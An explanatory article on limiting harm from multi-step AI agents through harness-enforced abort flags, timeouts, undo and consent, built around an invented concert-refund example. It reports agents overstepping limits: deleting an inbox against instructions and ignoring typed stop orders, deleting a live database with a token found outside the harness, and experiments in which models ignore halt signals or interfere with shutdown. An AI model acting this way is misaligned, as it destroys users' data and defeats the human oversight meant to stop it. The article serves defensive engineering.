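# Limiting the harm of multi-step AI agents with abort flags, timeouts and undo

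## How a multi-step agent acts, and what it means to bound its harm

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until the task is done. People use agents to write software, sort mail, manage cloud servers and update customer records. Such tasks usually take many actions, and some change things outside the conversation. If an agent goes wrong at its seventh action, closing the program does not reverse the first six.

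Engineers limit the damage with stop signals, time limits, ways to undo actions, and points at which a person has to agree. These ideas come from databases, which have long had to handle half-finished transactions; operating systems, which kill processes that hang; and emergency stops in machine safety. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by reward, have also worked on the problem. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this work under the names "side-effect avoidance" (penalising an agent for making some states of the world unreachable) and "reversibility".

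### The agent loop

The following example and its numbers are invented. A promoter cancels a concert that has 200 ticket orders at $50 each, $10,000 in all, and gives an agent the job of winding it up. The agent has to read the orders, mark them cancelled in the ticket database, refund the cards, email the buyers and delete the event's folder, which holds 30 files, including the seating plan, posters and supplier contracts.

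The program around the model is called the harness. It first sends the model a request containing the promoter's instruction and a description of every available tool, such as a function that queries the database or one that sends an email. The model replies with text, which can include a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the model a new request with everything so far. In the concert example, the model's first reply asks for a database query. The harness runs it and includes the 200 orders in the second request, and the model can then make another tool call.

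The loop normally ends when the model replies with a closing message for the user and no tool call. It also ends if a reply hits its length limit or the model refuses to continue, so a run can end partway without anyone stopping it.

A step is one request to the model together with the tool calls that follow from its reply. This is close to the definition in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026). One reply may hold many tool calls, so steps vary greatly in size. Reading the orders is a step with one call, while refunding the cards is a step with 200. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

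### Why limits belong in the harness

The promoter could add "email nobody until I agree" to her instruction. The model would read this along with the rest of the conversation and probably comply, but the added sentence only makes an unwanted call less likely. The harness can make the call impossible by blocking the email function until a record of her agreement exists. The principle behind this is Joshi's rule for builders that a model's reply "is a request, not a decision". Definitions of the harness have come to include this role. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists control mechanisms among the four elements a program must have to count as a harness, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) has the harness decide when execution may stop.

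An agent may not obey a limit that exists only as a written instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent deleted the inbox. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox without trouble. According to Yue, whose explanation Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces older conversation with a summary to save space, and the summary omitted her instruction.

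She then typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, but the agent kept issuing commands. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she ended the run by killing the processes on her computer. Someone replied to her that the bare word "stop" would have aborted everything, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox*. If that is right, the likely reason is that OpenClaw's own code looks for the bare word, while her longer messages went to the model as more input. The story rests on Yue's posts and screenshots, so it is little more than an illustration.

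*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. In 56 of them, the model did not follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction, and sometimes compaction had removed the instruction from the conversation, a problem that a better model would not fix.

The same study also gives reason not to trust the harness too readily. Harness failures contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, while the model was a cause in 168 (one report can have several causes). The most common gap was the shell, the tool that runs arbitrary commands on the computer. A harness may block its own delete function, but the agent can then delete the file with a shell command that the block doesn't cover. Zhong and colleagues found such loopholes in 77 reports. Some tools also run outside the harness. When a model uses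 the web search that Anthropic provides, the search usually runs in a loop on Anthropic's servers, and the developer's harness receives the results afterwards. A harness can therefore enforce limits, but only on the calls that pass through it.

### Side effects and the commit point

A side effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the model's own conversation. Marking the 200 orders cancelled has 200 side effects, while reading them has none.

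The key moment for limiting damage is the one after which a tool can no longer withdraw its side effect by itself. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, calls this the commit point. An email reaches it when the tool hands the message to the mail system for delivery. Before then, the tool can drop the message without anyone knowing. Afterwards, it can send a second email as a correction, but it can't take back the first.

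The commit point of a file edit is less clear-cut because it depends on what the tool keeps. A tool that overwrites the only copy commits as soon as it writes. If it saves the old text first, it can restore that text, and the commit point moves to when it deletes the saved copy. The tool's designer therefore has some choice about where the commit point falls, at least for effects that stay on machines the designer controls.

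### Wrong and unrecoverable

An agent's actions are a problem when they are both wrong and impossible to undo. If the agent marks the wrong concert's orders as cancelled, a person can correct the error in a minute, given a record of the earlier status. If it emails the right news to the right buyers, it has made no error, even though the emails can't be recalled.

Which of these a mistake turns out to be may depend little on the agent. In spring 2026 an agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, said that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that its credentials didn't match, and that it deleted a storage volume at the hosting company Railway to fix the problem. By his account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the deletion took nine seconds and the newest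 backup he could recover was three months old, so three months of reservations were lost.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's own account, reports that the company later recovered the database with all the customer's data. The deletion was a mistake either way, but it could be reversed only because Railway still had the data. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted immediately. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to the programming interface (*Changelog #0288*, 2026), so if an agent made the same mistake today, there would be two days to undo it.

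Of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the harm was recoverable, 40% described unrecoverable harm, 29% described harm that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% described harm that was easy to reverse. The true share of unrecoverable cases is probably lower, because people are more likely to complain publicly about files they lost for good than about files they got back.

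### Where the concert run could end

If a run goes as the promoter intended, with one kind of work per step, but ends early for any reason, what it leaves behind depends on where it stopped.

| Step | Tool calls | What remains if the run ends after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the orders | 1 | Nothing outside the conversation has changed. |
| 2. Mark them cancelled | 1 | The database shows 200 cancelled orders. No buyer has been repaid or told. |
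| 3. Refund the cards | 200 | $10,000 has gone back to the buyers, who do not know why. |
| 4. Email the buyers | 200 | The buyers have their money and the news. The folder is still there, and anyone can delete it later. |
| 5. Delete the event's files | 1 | The job is complete. The 30 files are gone unless the storage service keeps deleted files for a time. |

Stopping an agent early can cause harm. If the agent has chosen the right concert, stopping after step 2 leaves 200 people with tickets that no longer work, no refund and no explanation. The promoter would much prefer that the agent finish.

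The same steps cause harm if the promoter has two concerts with 200 orders each, and she cancelled Friday's but the agent reads Saturday's at step 1. Every later call succeeds but acts on the wrong concert. After step 1 there is nothing to repair. After step 2 someone has to restore 200 records. After step 3 the promoter has to ask 200 people to return $50 each, and some will not. After step 4 the agent has wrongly told those people that the concert is off, and a correction will come too late for anyone who has already made other plans. Step 5 removes the seating plan for a show that is going ahead.

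A run can also break in the middle of a step. If the email tool fails after 120 messages, the agent will see the error and try to recover, perhaps by sending all 200 again. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how such recoveries turn out. They searched recordings of agents in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated everyday apps, for cases where a block of code had failed after some of its changes had taken effect. In 30 of the 143 such cases with a clear outcome, the agent's recovery did harm that remained when the run ended. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they put the rate at about one in four. Relying on the agent to repair a failed step is therefore a poor substitute for a limit set in advance.

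### Bounded harm

Bounded harm means that there is a limit, known before the run, on how much unrecoverable damage a faulty plan can do. It does not require the agent to be right. An agent that picks the correct concert in 999 runs out of 1,000 is a good agent, but in the remaining run it can still carry out all the refunds, emails and deletions for Saturday. A better model makes such runs rarer but does not reduce the damage each one can do.

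The concert promoter could set the limit with two rules in the harness. The first allows only 10 refunds and 10 emails until she has reviewed them. The second moves the folder to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting it. Before her review, the agent can then refund at most $500 in error and misinform at most 10 people, compared with $10,000 and 200 people without the rules. No file is lost if somebody notices the mistake within the 30 days. She can work all this out in advance without estimating how often the model makes mistakes.

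The sums hold only if every refund, email and deletion goes through the harness and follows its rules, a condition that Khan calls complete mediation. This condition failed in the PocketOS incident, when the agent found an access token stored on the user's machine and sent its deletion request straight to Railway, so a rule attached to a "delete volume" tool would not have caught the request.

Four levers are available for setting such limits:

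- A stop signal limits how many further actions begin, but it cannot recall the ones that have already taken effect.
- A time limit caps how long an operation or a plan may go on, and does little against a mistake that takes nine seconds.
- Undo limits how long damage lasts where someone can restore or offset what was there before, which is no help with an email that a buyer has read.
- Consent limits which actions start at all, and is only as good as the judgment of the person who gives it.

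How much a lever limits harm depends on whether the action is split into many calls or made in one. Step 4 of the concert task sends 200 separate emails. If the promoter sees the first complaint and presses stop after 60 have gone out, a harness that checks for the signal before each call will hold back the other 140. Step 5 is a single call in which the harness passes the folder's name to the storage service, which deletes the folder. The promoter has no reason to press stop before that call, and pressing it afterward can't prevent the deletion.

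The PocketOS deletion was a single call, one web request to one address. Zhong and colleagues collected a similar case, in which an agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde. An unescaped tilde means the user's home directory in the shell, so the command deleted that instead. A stop button is useless against a call like this, however quickly someone reaches it. To prevent lasting harm, either a person must refuse the call before the harness runs it, or someone must have made the deletion reversible in advance.

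## Stop signals checked between steps

A harness that checks for a stop between calls usually does so by reading a stored value, called an abort flag, before it starts more work. The flag can be a variable in memory, a row in a database or a file on disk, as long as something outside the agent's loop can change it, such as a button on the promoter's screen or a separate program that watches the run.

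People stop agents fairly often. Joshi counted events in about three weeks of one person's use of Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop harness, and found 40 turns that the person had stopped beside 320 that ran to completion. (A turn is everything between the message that starts the work and the moment the harness hands control back.)

### The algorithm

In this pseudocode, the text after a # is a comment.

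```
stop_flag = false        # anyone outside the loop may set this to true;
                         # nothing inside the loop sets it back

repeat:
    if stop_flag: end the run with reason "stopped"
    reply = send_request_to_model(conversation)
    if reply has no tool calls: end the run with reason "finished"

    for each call in reply:
        if stop_flag:
            record "not run" for this call and all later ones
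            end the run with reason "stopped"
        result = run_tool(call)
        add result to conversation
```

The flag stays set for the rest of the run. If the first code to read it also cleared it, any other code that had to stop, such as the loop of a second agent writing the emails, would miss it. Only a person who starts a new run should clear it.

The check before the model request keeps the agent from planning further, and the check before each tool call prevents side effects. A model often takes many seconds to reply, so a stop signal is likely to arrive while the harness is waiting. If the reply contains tool calls, only the check before each tool call keeps the harness from running them.

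### The race when the harness checks once per step

Programmers call it a race when the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. Joshi lists checking once per step as a low-overhead option, with the drawback that a tool can still run after the stop signal. In the concert run, many tool calls can still run after it.

Suppose the harness reads the flag only at the top of the outer loop. It reads "false" and requests step 3 from the model, which returns 200 refund calls. The harness starts making them at two a second. Five seconds later, after ten refunds, the promoter presses stop. The flag is now true, but the harness doesn't read it again until it has made the other 190 refunds, bringing the total to $10,000. With a check before every call, it would have stopped at ten or eleven refunds, about $500.

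Even then, the promoter can press stop just after the harness reads "false" and just before it starts the call. At most one call gets through this way, or one for each call that the harness is starting in parallel. That is tolerable for most tools. For the others, the harness can use a lock, which only one piece of code can hold at a time. The harness takes the lock, reads the flag, starts the call if the flag is still false, and releases the lock. The code behind the stop button must take the same lock before it sets the flag, so every call either starts before the flag is set or does not start at all. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for groups of agents, in which a gateway checks each outside effect again just before it commits, under the same lock that incoming stop commands have to take.

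It is safer to put the checks inside `send_request_to_model` and `run_tool`, because every model request and tool call has to pass through those functions. A programmer who instead adds the check to each route by hand will eventually miss one, since a harness has more routes to a request or call than the pseudocode suggests. For example, there is code that retries failed requests and code that summarises long conversations. Joshi counted 62 exits from the function that runs a turn in Crewroom.

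### What else a stop has to reach

Other things are usually happening alongside the loop. The harness may be waiting to retry a failed request, a question may be open on the promoter's screen, and a helper agent started by the first agent may be working on the emails. Joshi sets out five invariants for a stop (rules that should hold in every run) and reports how Crewroom did on each.

| Invariant | In the concert run | Result in Crewroom |
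|---|---|---|
| Once the harness accepts a stop, no tool starts and no model request goes out. | Refund 61 does not begin. | Tests passed. |
| The harness withdraws every open approval request. | The question "Delete 30 files?" can no longer take an answer. | Tests passed. |
| Helper agents stop and report who stopped them. | The helper sends no more emails. | Tests passed. |
| What the harness later tells the model about the stop is true. | The conversation does not list a refund as aborted if the money went out. | False in a test with a running command. |
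| The process runs its closing routines and exits with the right code. | A program that launched the agent can tell a stopped run from a finished one. | False in the same test. |

Retries are a common way to break the first invariant. Suppose the model provider is overloaded and the harness is waiting 30 seconds before it tries again. The promoter presses stop, which cuts the wait short with an error. The retry code treats this like any other error, so it sends the request again or switches to a backup model. Joshi lists this among the cases to test. The remedy is to give a stop its own error type, which the retry code must pass on without handling.

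The harness can mishandle an open approval request in two ways. If it leaves the request on the screen, somebody may tap "Allow" after the stop, and the deletion will run. Each request therefore needs an identifier, so that the harness can reject an answer to one it has withdrawn. The harness can also err by closing the request and telling the model that the promoter denied it. When she resumes the run later, the model will act as if she had refused the deletion, although she only wanted a pause.

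A helper agent runs its own loop, so either it must read the same flag or the parent agent's harness must pass the stop signal to it. Joshi warns in particular about commands that a helper started early, which can outlive the helper. The test for this starts two helpers, stops the parent and checks for any process still running.

Some harnesses leave a marker on disk so that they can resume a run after a crash. If the marker survives a deliberate stop, the next launch will continue the stopped work. Joshi observed this but has not confirmed it in a test. A flag that exists only in memory can also let stopped work resume after a restart, because the flag disappears with the process.

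Race conditions make stops hard to test, since a stop that works nine times may fail the tenth. Joshi recommends stopping the harness in every phase: before a request, during a reply, with a question open, during a tool call and while it waits to retry. A test should repeat the phases most prone to races thirty times, and it should use a counter to determine the order of events, because two events in the same millisecond have the same timestamp. One of Crewroom's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. These are one developer's tests of an unpublished program, so they are better evidence of what can break than of how often it does.

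### Asking running code to stop, and killing it

The flag prevents new steps from starting. If a tool is already running when the stop signal arrives, there are two ways to end it.

With cooperative cancellation, the running code has to check for the stop signal itself. A refund tool working through a list of orders can check after each refund and, if the signal is set, record its progress and return, so that no refund is left half-finished. This works only if the tool's author wrote those checks, and a tool waiting for a response from the payment company can't check for the signal until the response arrives.

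With forced cancellation, the operating system ends the process regardless of what the code is doing. This works on a tool that hangs, but it can leave behind a half-written file or an unreleased lock. Many programs first send a signal that the tool can act on, wait a few seconds, and then kill the process if it is still running.

A shell command often starts other programs, which must also be killed because ending the shell alone can leave them running. Unix-like systems therefore put related processes in a process group, which a program can signal all at once. Joshi describes killing the group as the clean option, though it leaves partial work. A program can still leave its group, as background services do on purpose, and then the signal doesn't reach it. In 15 of 88 runs of Crewroom, processes that tools had started were still running one second after the harness exited. Joshi did not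 measure how long they lasted.

One of Joshi's tests shows that a harness can record a command as aborted while it is still running. Crewroom ran in its one-shot mode, in which it takes a single instruction and exits when done, with a script in place of a real model. A tool started a 30-second command, and four seconds in, the test typed Ctrl-C, the usual key for interrupting a program. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect. The harness waited for it and exited after about 30 seconds with code 0, which means success. All three runs had this result. No new model request followed, so the first invariant held, but the two about honest reporting failed.

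When Joshi killed the whole harness at the four-second mark instead, the command died with it, also three times out of three.

The false record may do more harm than the failed stop. Suppose the 30-second command had been a script that refunds 200 cards. The promoter reads that it was aborted, fixes whatever had worried her and runs it again, so every buyer is refunded twice and gets $100. If the harness had reported "stop requested, command still running", she would have known to wait and check the result.

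Killing a process also can't stop work that is already happening on another machine. Once a payment company has received a refund request, it can still issue the refund after the program that sent the request is killed, but the program won't be running to read the response.

### How much gets through before a stop takes effect

A simple formula gives the damage that a stop fails to prevent:

*effects after trouble starts = rate × (time to notice + time to react + time to deliver the stop) + calls in flight*

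The rate is the number of side effects per second. Time to notice runs from the first wrong action until a person or program detects the problem. Time to react runs from then until that person or program sends the stop signal, and time to deliver is how long the signal takes to reach the code that reads the flag. Calls in flight are those that have started but not returned when the signal arrives.

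In the run where the agent refunds Saturday's buyers by mistake, it issues refunds one at a time, two per second. The promoter is watching the list of refunds and notices the wrong date after 20 seconds. She takes 10 seconds to find the button, and the signal takes 1 second to arrive. By then the agent has made 2 × 31 = 62 refunds, and it finishes the one in progress, for a total of 63, or $3,150. The stop prevents the other 137 refunds, worth $6,850. If she had been at lunch, it would have prevented none, because all 200 refunds take only 100 seconds.

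Nearly all of the 31 seconds is human time, so cutting the delivery time from 1 second to 0.1 seconds would prevent only about two refunds. A small program could compare the event on each refund with the event in the promoter's instruction and set the flag by itself within a second. Then 2 × (1 + 0 + 1) + 1 = 5 refunds would get through, or $250.

Slowing the agent down is even easier. At one refund every five seconds, the promoter's 31 seconds would cost her about seven refunds, or $350. The whole job would take just under 17 minutes, which hardly matters to people who wait days for money to appear on a card. Speeding it up is dangerous, because a harness that runs ten refunds at a time and completes 20 a second would finish all 200 in ten seconds, before she had noticed anything.

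Stop commands can take longer to arrive when agents run on several machines. In pilot runs of AIRLOCK, whose agents ran on three sites, 99% of stop commands arrived within about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, depending on the site. In the main runs, that time rose to 2.3 seconds at the busiest site. A delay that long would allow four or five more refunds at the promoter's pace, or many more file deletions, which a computer can carry out much faster.

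TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that a developer had accused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, of deleting 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The only source is the developer's Reddit post, since deleted, so the story may be wrong in its details or altogether. At the reported rate of about 468 files a second, someone who noticed after ten seconds and took five more to press stop would lose about 7,000 files, and someone who pressed stop within two seconds could still lose more than 900.

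Even those sums assume that a stop can take effect between one file and the next. At 468 files a second, the agent probably ran one or a few commands that deleted files in bulk, and almost certainly did not make a separate tool call for each file. The in-flight term is then a single call that deletes tens of thousands of files. To interrupt it, the harness would have to kill the command's process. Doing so after 15 seconds could have saved about 41,000 files.

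### Safe stopping points

Stopping as fast as possible is sometimes a mistake. Suppose that for each order, the promoter's refund tool sends $50 back to the card and then writes "refunded" beside the order in the database. If the harness kills the tool between those steps, the buyer has the money but the database has no record of it, so the next run will pay that buyer again. Letting the tool finish both steps would have taken a fraction of a second.

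Interrupting a change to a database can be worse. At step 2 the agent marks 200 orders cancelled with one command. Most databases treat such a command as a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so if it is killed halfway, the database restores the old values. But an agent might write a script that updates the orders one by one, and killing it after 120 leaves 80 people with valid tickets for a cancelled concert. Or the agent might be killed while moving the ticket prices to a new table, after deleting the old column but before filling the new one. Every program that looks up a price then fails, for every concert the promoter runs. If the agent had finished the move, even an unwanted one, the promoter would still have a working shop.

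A safe stopping point is a moment when the records agree with one another and with what has happened outside. The programmer groups actions that belong together into a unit, and the harness reads the flag before and after each unit but doesn't interrupt it. This lengthens the delay, because everything left in the unit counts as in flight in the delay formula. If a unit is one refund and its database entry, at most one extra refund goes out after the stop signal. If all 200 refunds are one unit, the stop button has no effect once they start. Units should therefore be short, and each needs a time limit in case it hangs.

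Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, proposes a standard halt message for agents whose rules allow for one. An agent that receives a halt should complete only "the minimal step needed to leave a safe state" and then report what it did. It may not treat the unfinished task as a reason to continue. The weakness is that the model decides what the minimal step is. After cancelling 200 tickets, it might well conclude that the only safe state is one in which everybody has a refund, and so finish the whole task despite the halt. The model doesn't have this choice if a programmer marks the units of work in advance.

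Sometimes the harness still has to kill a tool in the middle of a unit because the tool hangs or the machine fails. Joshi's rule is to log each call with side effects before the tool starts. Any call without a logged result afterwards gets the note "outcome unknown, check before repeating", so somebody can check that one refund with the payment company.

A stop after step 2 leaves the buyers unpaid even if the records are consistent. The harness can report this, but the promoter has to decide whether to resume.

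Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to let human overseers interrupt those systems with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, so engineers have to define one for each system. An agent that refunds concert tickets is unlikely to count as high-risk, a category that covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

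### Why the harness has to read the flag

Summer Yue's typed orders did not stop OpenClaw. A typed message is a poor stop signal partly because the model may not read it in time. According to Joshi, some harnesses queue a message that arrives during a run until the turn ends, when the agent has already finished. Others add it to the next model request, but even these may first run every tool call in the reply they already have.

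The model also has to comply with the halt. Munirathinam tested this by giving an agent the harmless job of looking up a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, then writing a summary. After the agent's first or second command, the halt appeared either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with 20 trials for each way of delivering the halt.

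Neither model stopped in any of the 40 trials. After the halt signal, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the job. They mentioned the signal in all 20 final answers when it was in the conversation, though only after finishing the work, and in none when it was in the command output.

Developers train models to distrust instructions in tool output because attackers plant them there, so ignoring a halt in tool output is partly what developers intended. The remaining commands were also harmless, and a model might be more hesitant to continue if each one cost somebody $50. Neither point explains the 20 trials in which the halt was in the conversation and the models acknowledged it too late.

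The result does not hold for all models. On the same task, with the halt in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials (80%), while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Munirathinam also tested notices that tell an agent at login to stay off a server. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 of those trials, so it can obey such a notice before it has started work. Munirathinam concludes that requests work better at login than in mid-task. Gemini, however, withdrew in only 11 of 20 trials at login, fewer than the 16 in which it stopped mid-task, though with samples this small the difference could be chance.

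These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may behave differently, but the evidence is mixed. In a later experiment with simulated tools, Munirathinam gave a halt signal to six models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more recent Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped every time, and each of the other five stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, in 1,072 simulated scenarios where another model played a user who pressed the agent to do something unsafe. Failure to respond to an interruption was among the less common of the 16 kinds of failure tested. However, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of all episodes on average, so even a less common failure could still be frequent. Other researchers have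 found that some models interfere with a shutdown to finish their task.

People often want to correct an agent without stopping it, for example by typing "I meant Friday's concert". *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested such corrections on 165 web tasks, inserting the new message about 60% of the way through. When the message added a requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, met the updated goal about 55% of the time. Some of the failures must be due to the difficulty of the tasks rather than to the corrections. Still, if the agent is refunding the wrong people, the promoter is better off stopping it and starting again than explaining the mistake while it works.

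Munirathinam took the decision to stop away from the model by adding an interceptor, code in the harness that scanned every tool result for the halt text and ended the loop when it found it. In the experiment with six models, the interceptor stopped the agent in 120 of 120 trials and never triggered in 60 runs without a halt. Without it, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 trials and made a total of 195 further tool calls in the rest. Munirathinam acknowledges that the perfect score follows from the interceptor's design and doesn't reveal anything new about AI. The result does confirm that the code works with six real models, including when they make several calls in one reply.

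If an agent looks for the halt in tool results, anyone who can write text that the agent reads can stop it. A buyer could enter the halt line as their name on a ticket order, and the concert run would end at step 1. An abort flag avoids this because it travels by a separate route that buyers can't write to. Joshi suggests making a stop its own type of message, which goes ahead of everything else in the queue and includes the sender's name.

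### What frameworks and MCP promise

Most developers build agents on an existing framework, and its documentation determines what they can expect a stop to do. Zhan and colleagues compared the official documentation and released code of seven products. Five are libraries for building agents: LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel. The other two are protocols, which define the messages that separate programs exchange. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand tasks to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools that often run on other companies' machines.

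| Product and version | What a developer can stop | What happens to work already under way |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.16 | One run, or many at once | The run's worker stops, but a tool call may already have started. |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | One run, or the whole runtime | Asynchronous tools and running code stop. Synchronous tools and the current message finish. |
| CrewAI 1.15.28 | Nothing directly; it has only time and iteration limits | Checks and human review come after the work is done. |
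| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 | A streamed run, at once or after the current turn | Asynchronous tools stop at their next pause. Synchronous tools run on. |
| Semantic Kernel 1.45.0 | A group of cooperating agents (experimental), or the runtime | The current message finishes, and agents that already have messages continue. |
| A2A 1.0 | One task at a time | The other agent attempts to cancel, "but success is not guaranteed". |
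| MCP, July 2026 revision | A request or a task | The receiver may ignore the cancellation. |

When a cancellation takes effect depends on whether the tool is synchronous or asynchronous. An asynchronous function pauses at marked points to let other code run, and a cancellation takes effect at the next pause. A synchronous function keeps control until it returns. If the promoter's programmer writes one synchronous tool that loops over all 200 refunds, a cancel command in the OpenAI Agents SDK will not interrupt it. If the tool is asynchronous and pauses after each refund, it stops after the current one. The agent behaves the same way with either kind of tool until somebody tries to stop it.

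CrewAI is unusual in having no stop command. A developer can attach a function that runs before each tool call and have it check an abort flag. But Zhan and colleagues report that such a hook can "fail open": if it crashes with certain errors, the tool call goes ahead. A flag check that fails this way is worse than none, because whoever relies on it believes they can stop the agent.

MCP gives the weakest guarantee about work in progress. Its specification says that a program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". This is reasonable, because a protocol cannot force a program on somebody else's machine to do anything, and some work cannot be reversed once it starts. A cancellation is therefore only a request. After sending one, the harness should treat the tool call as still running until the tool confirms that it has stopped, and record the outcome as unknown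 if no confirmation comes.

Suppose the promoter's email tool is an MCP server run by a mailing company, and it offers a function that takes a list of 200 addresses. The harness can send all 200 in one call, but if she then presses stop, it can only ask the company's server to cancel. Alternatively, it can make 200 calls with one address each and check the flag before every call. This is slower and takes more requests, but a stop prevents every email the harness has not yet requested, regardless of how the server handles cancellations.

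## Timeouts for steps and deadlines for plans

A stop signal works only if a person or a program sends it in time, but a time limit works with nobody watching, because the harness sets it in advance and acts when the time runs out. A timeout is the longest the harness will wait for one operation, such as ten seconds for a refund. A deadline is a fixed time by which the whole plan must end, including all its retries. If the promoter starts the concert run at 14:00 with a deadline of 14:20, the harness starts no operation after 14:20, however many refunds it has had to repeat.

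Developers often have to set these time limits themselves. gRPC, a widely used system for calls between programs, sets no deadline by default, so a program can wait for a reply effectively forever, according to the *Deadlines* page of its documentation.

### What a timeout ends

When a timeout expires, the harness stops waiting, but the work may continue. Joshi gave a command in Crewroom a three-second timeout. The harness reported that the command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running, finished its side effect and held up the turn for 45 seconds. This was a single run, but it shows that a programmer can write a timeout and forget the separate code needed to kill the command.

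A caller can't kill work that runs on another company's server either. When a gRPC deadline passes, the server's copy of gRPC cancels the call, but the application must still check for the cancellation and stop any work it started. gRPC's *Status Codes* therefore warns that a caller may receive the "deadline exceeded" error even when the operation succeeded.

### A refund with an unknown outcome

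Suppose the harness sends the payment company a request to refund $50 for order 117 and gets no reply within ten seconds. Three things could have happened, and the right response depends on which one did.

| What happened | Buyer's total if the harness gives up | Buyer's total if it sends the refund again |
|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived. | $0 | $50 |
| The company is still working on it. | $50 | $100 |
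| The company paid, but its reply never came back. | $50 | $100 |

The harness can't tell these cases apart because in each one it sent a request and got no reply. Retrying is right in the first case and wrong in the other two. If six of the 200 refunds time out and the company completed four of them, retrying all six overpays by $200, and giving up on all six leaves two buyers without their money. Some payment companies refuse to refund more than the buyer paid, which would prevent the overpayment, but no comparable check stops a second email.

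Waiting longer makes the second case rarer but doesn't help with the other two. Asking the company for its list of refunds helps more. If order 117 is on the list, the refund went through. If it isn't, the request may have been lost or may still be in a queue, and sending another request could still pay the buyer twice.

An error reply can also leave it unclear whether a request took effect. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers who use the payment company to treat the outcome of a request as indeterminate if it returns a general server error (code 500), since the request may still have had side effects. The harness should then give the model Joshi's note, "outcome unknown, check before repeating", because a model that reads "refund failed" will probably ask for the refund again.

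### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that a repeated request takes effect only once.

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a random key and saves it beside the order.
2. It sends the refund request with the key. The company records the key, pays the $50 and stores its reply, but the reply never reaches the harness.
3. After ten seconds, the harness sends the same request with the same key.
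4. The company finds the key in its records and returns the stored reply without paying again.

If the first request had never arrived, the company would treat the retry as new and pay once. The harness no longer has to determine whether the first request arrived.

Along with the key, the company has to store the details of the original request and its reply. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its API saves the status code and body of the first reply, and compares the details of each repeat with those of the original. If a bug changes the amount from $50 to $60 but keeps the same key, the company returns an error. The company also has to handle a repeat that arrives while the original is still running. Stripe stores no result for a request that conflicts with one in progress, so the caller can try again later. The company must save the key and the refund together, because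 if its program crashed after paying but before recording the key, the retry would look like a new request.

Version 1 of Stripe's API returns the saved reply even when it was a 500 error, so retrying a failed refund with the same key will never make it succeed. Stripe says not to try a new key until the outcome of the original request is known. Version 2 instead tries to complete the failed work when the caller retries.

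Keys also expire. Stripe may delete them once they are at least 24 hours old, and Chargebee's keys last only 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests* page. If the concert run stops on Friday evening and someone resumes it on Monday, the payment company may have deleted Friday's keys. The harness then has to look up each refund whose outcome is uncertain before it sends anything.

The harness should create one key for each intended refund instead of reusing the identifier that model providers attach to each tool call. If the model asks for the same refund again, the new call has a new identifier and the buyer gets a second payment. Joshi also lists weak models that put blank or duplicate identifiers in one reply. With those as keys, the company could reject one buyer's refund because it had already seen the key with another buyer's order. A key saved beside the order avoids both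 problems. It also protects a run restored from an earlier checkpoint, as long as restoring the checkpoint doesn't erase the key.

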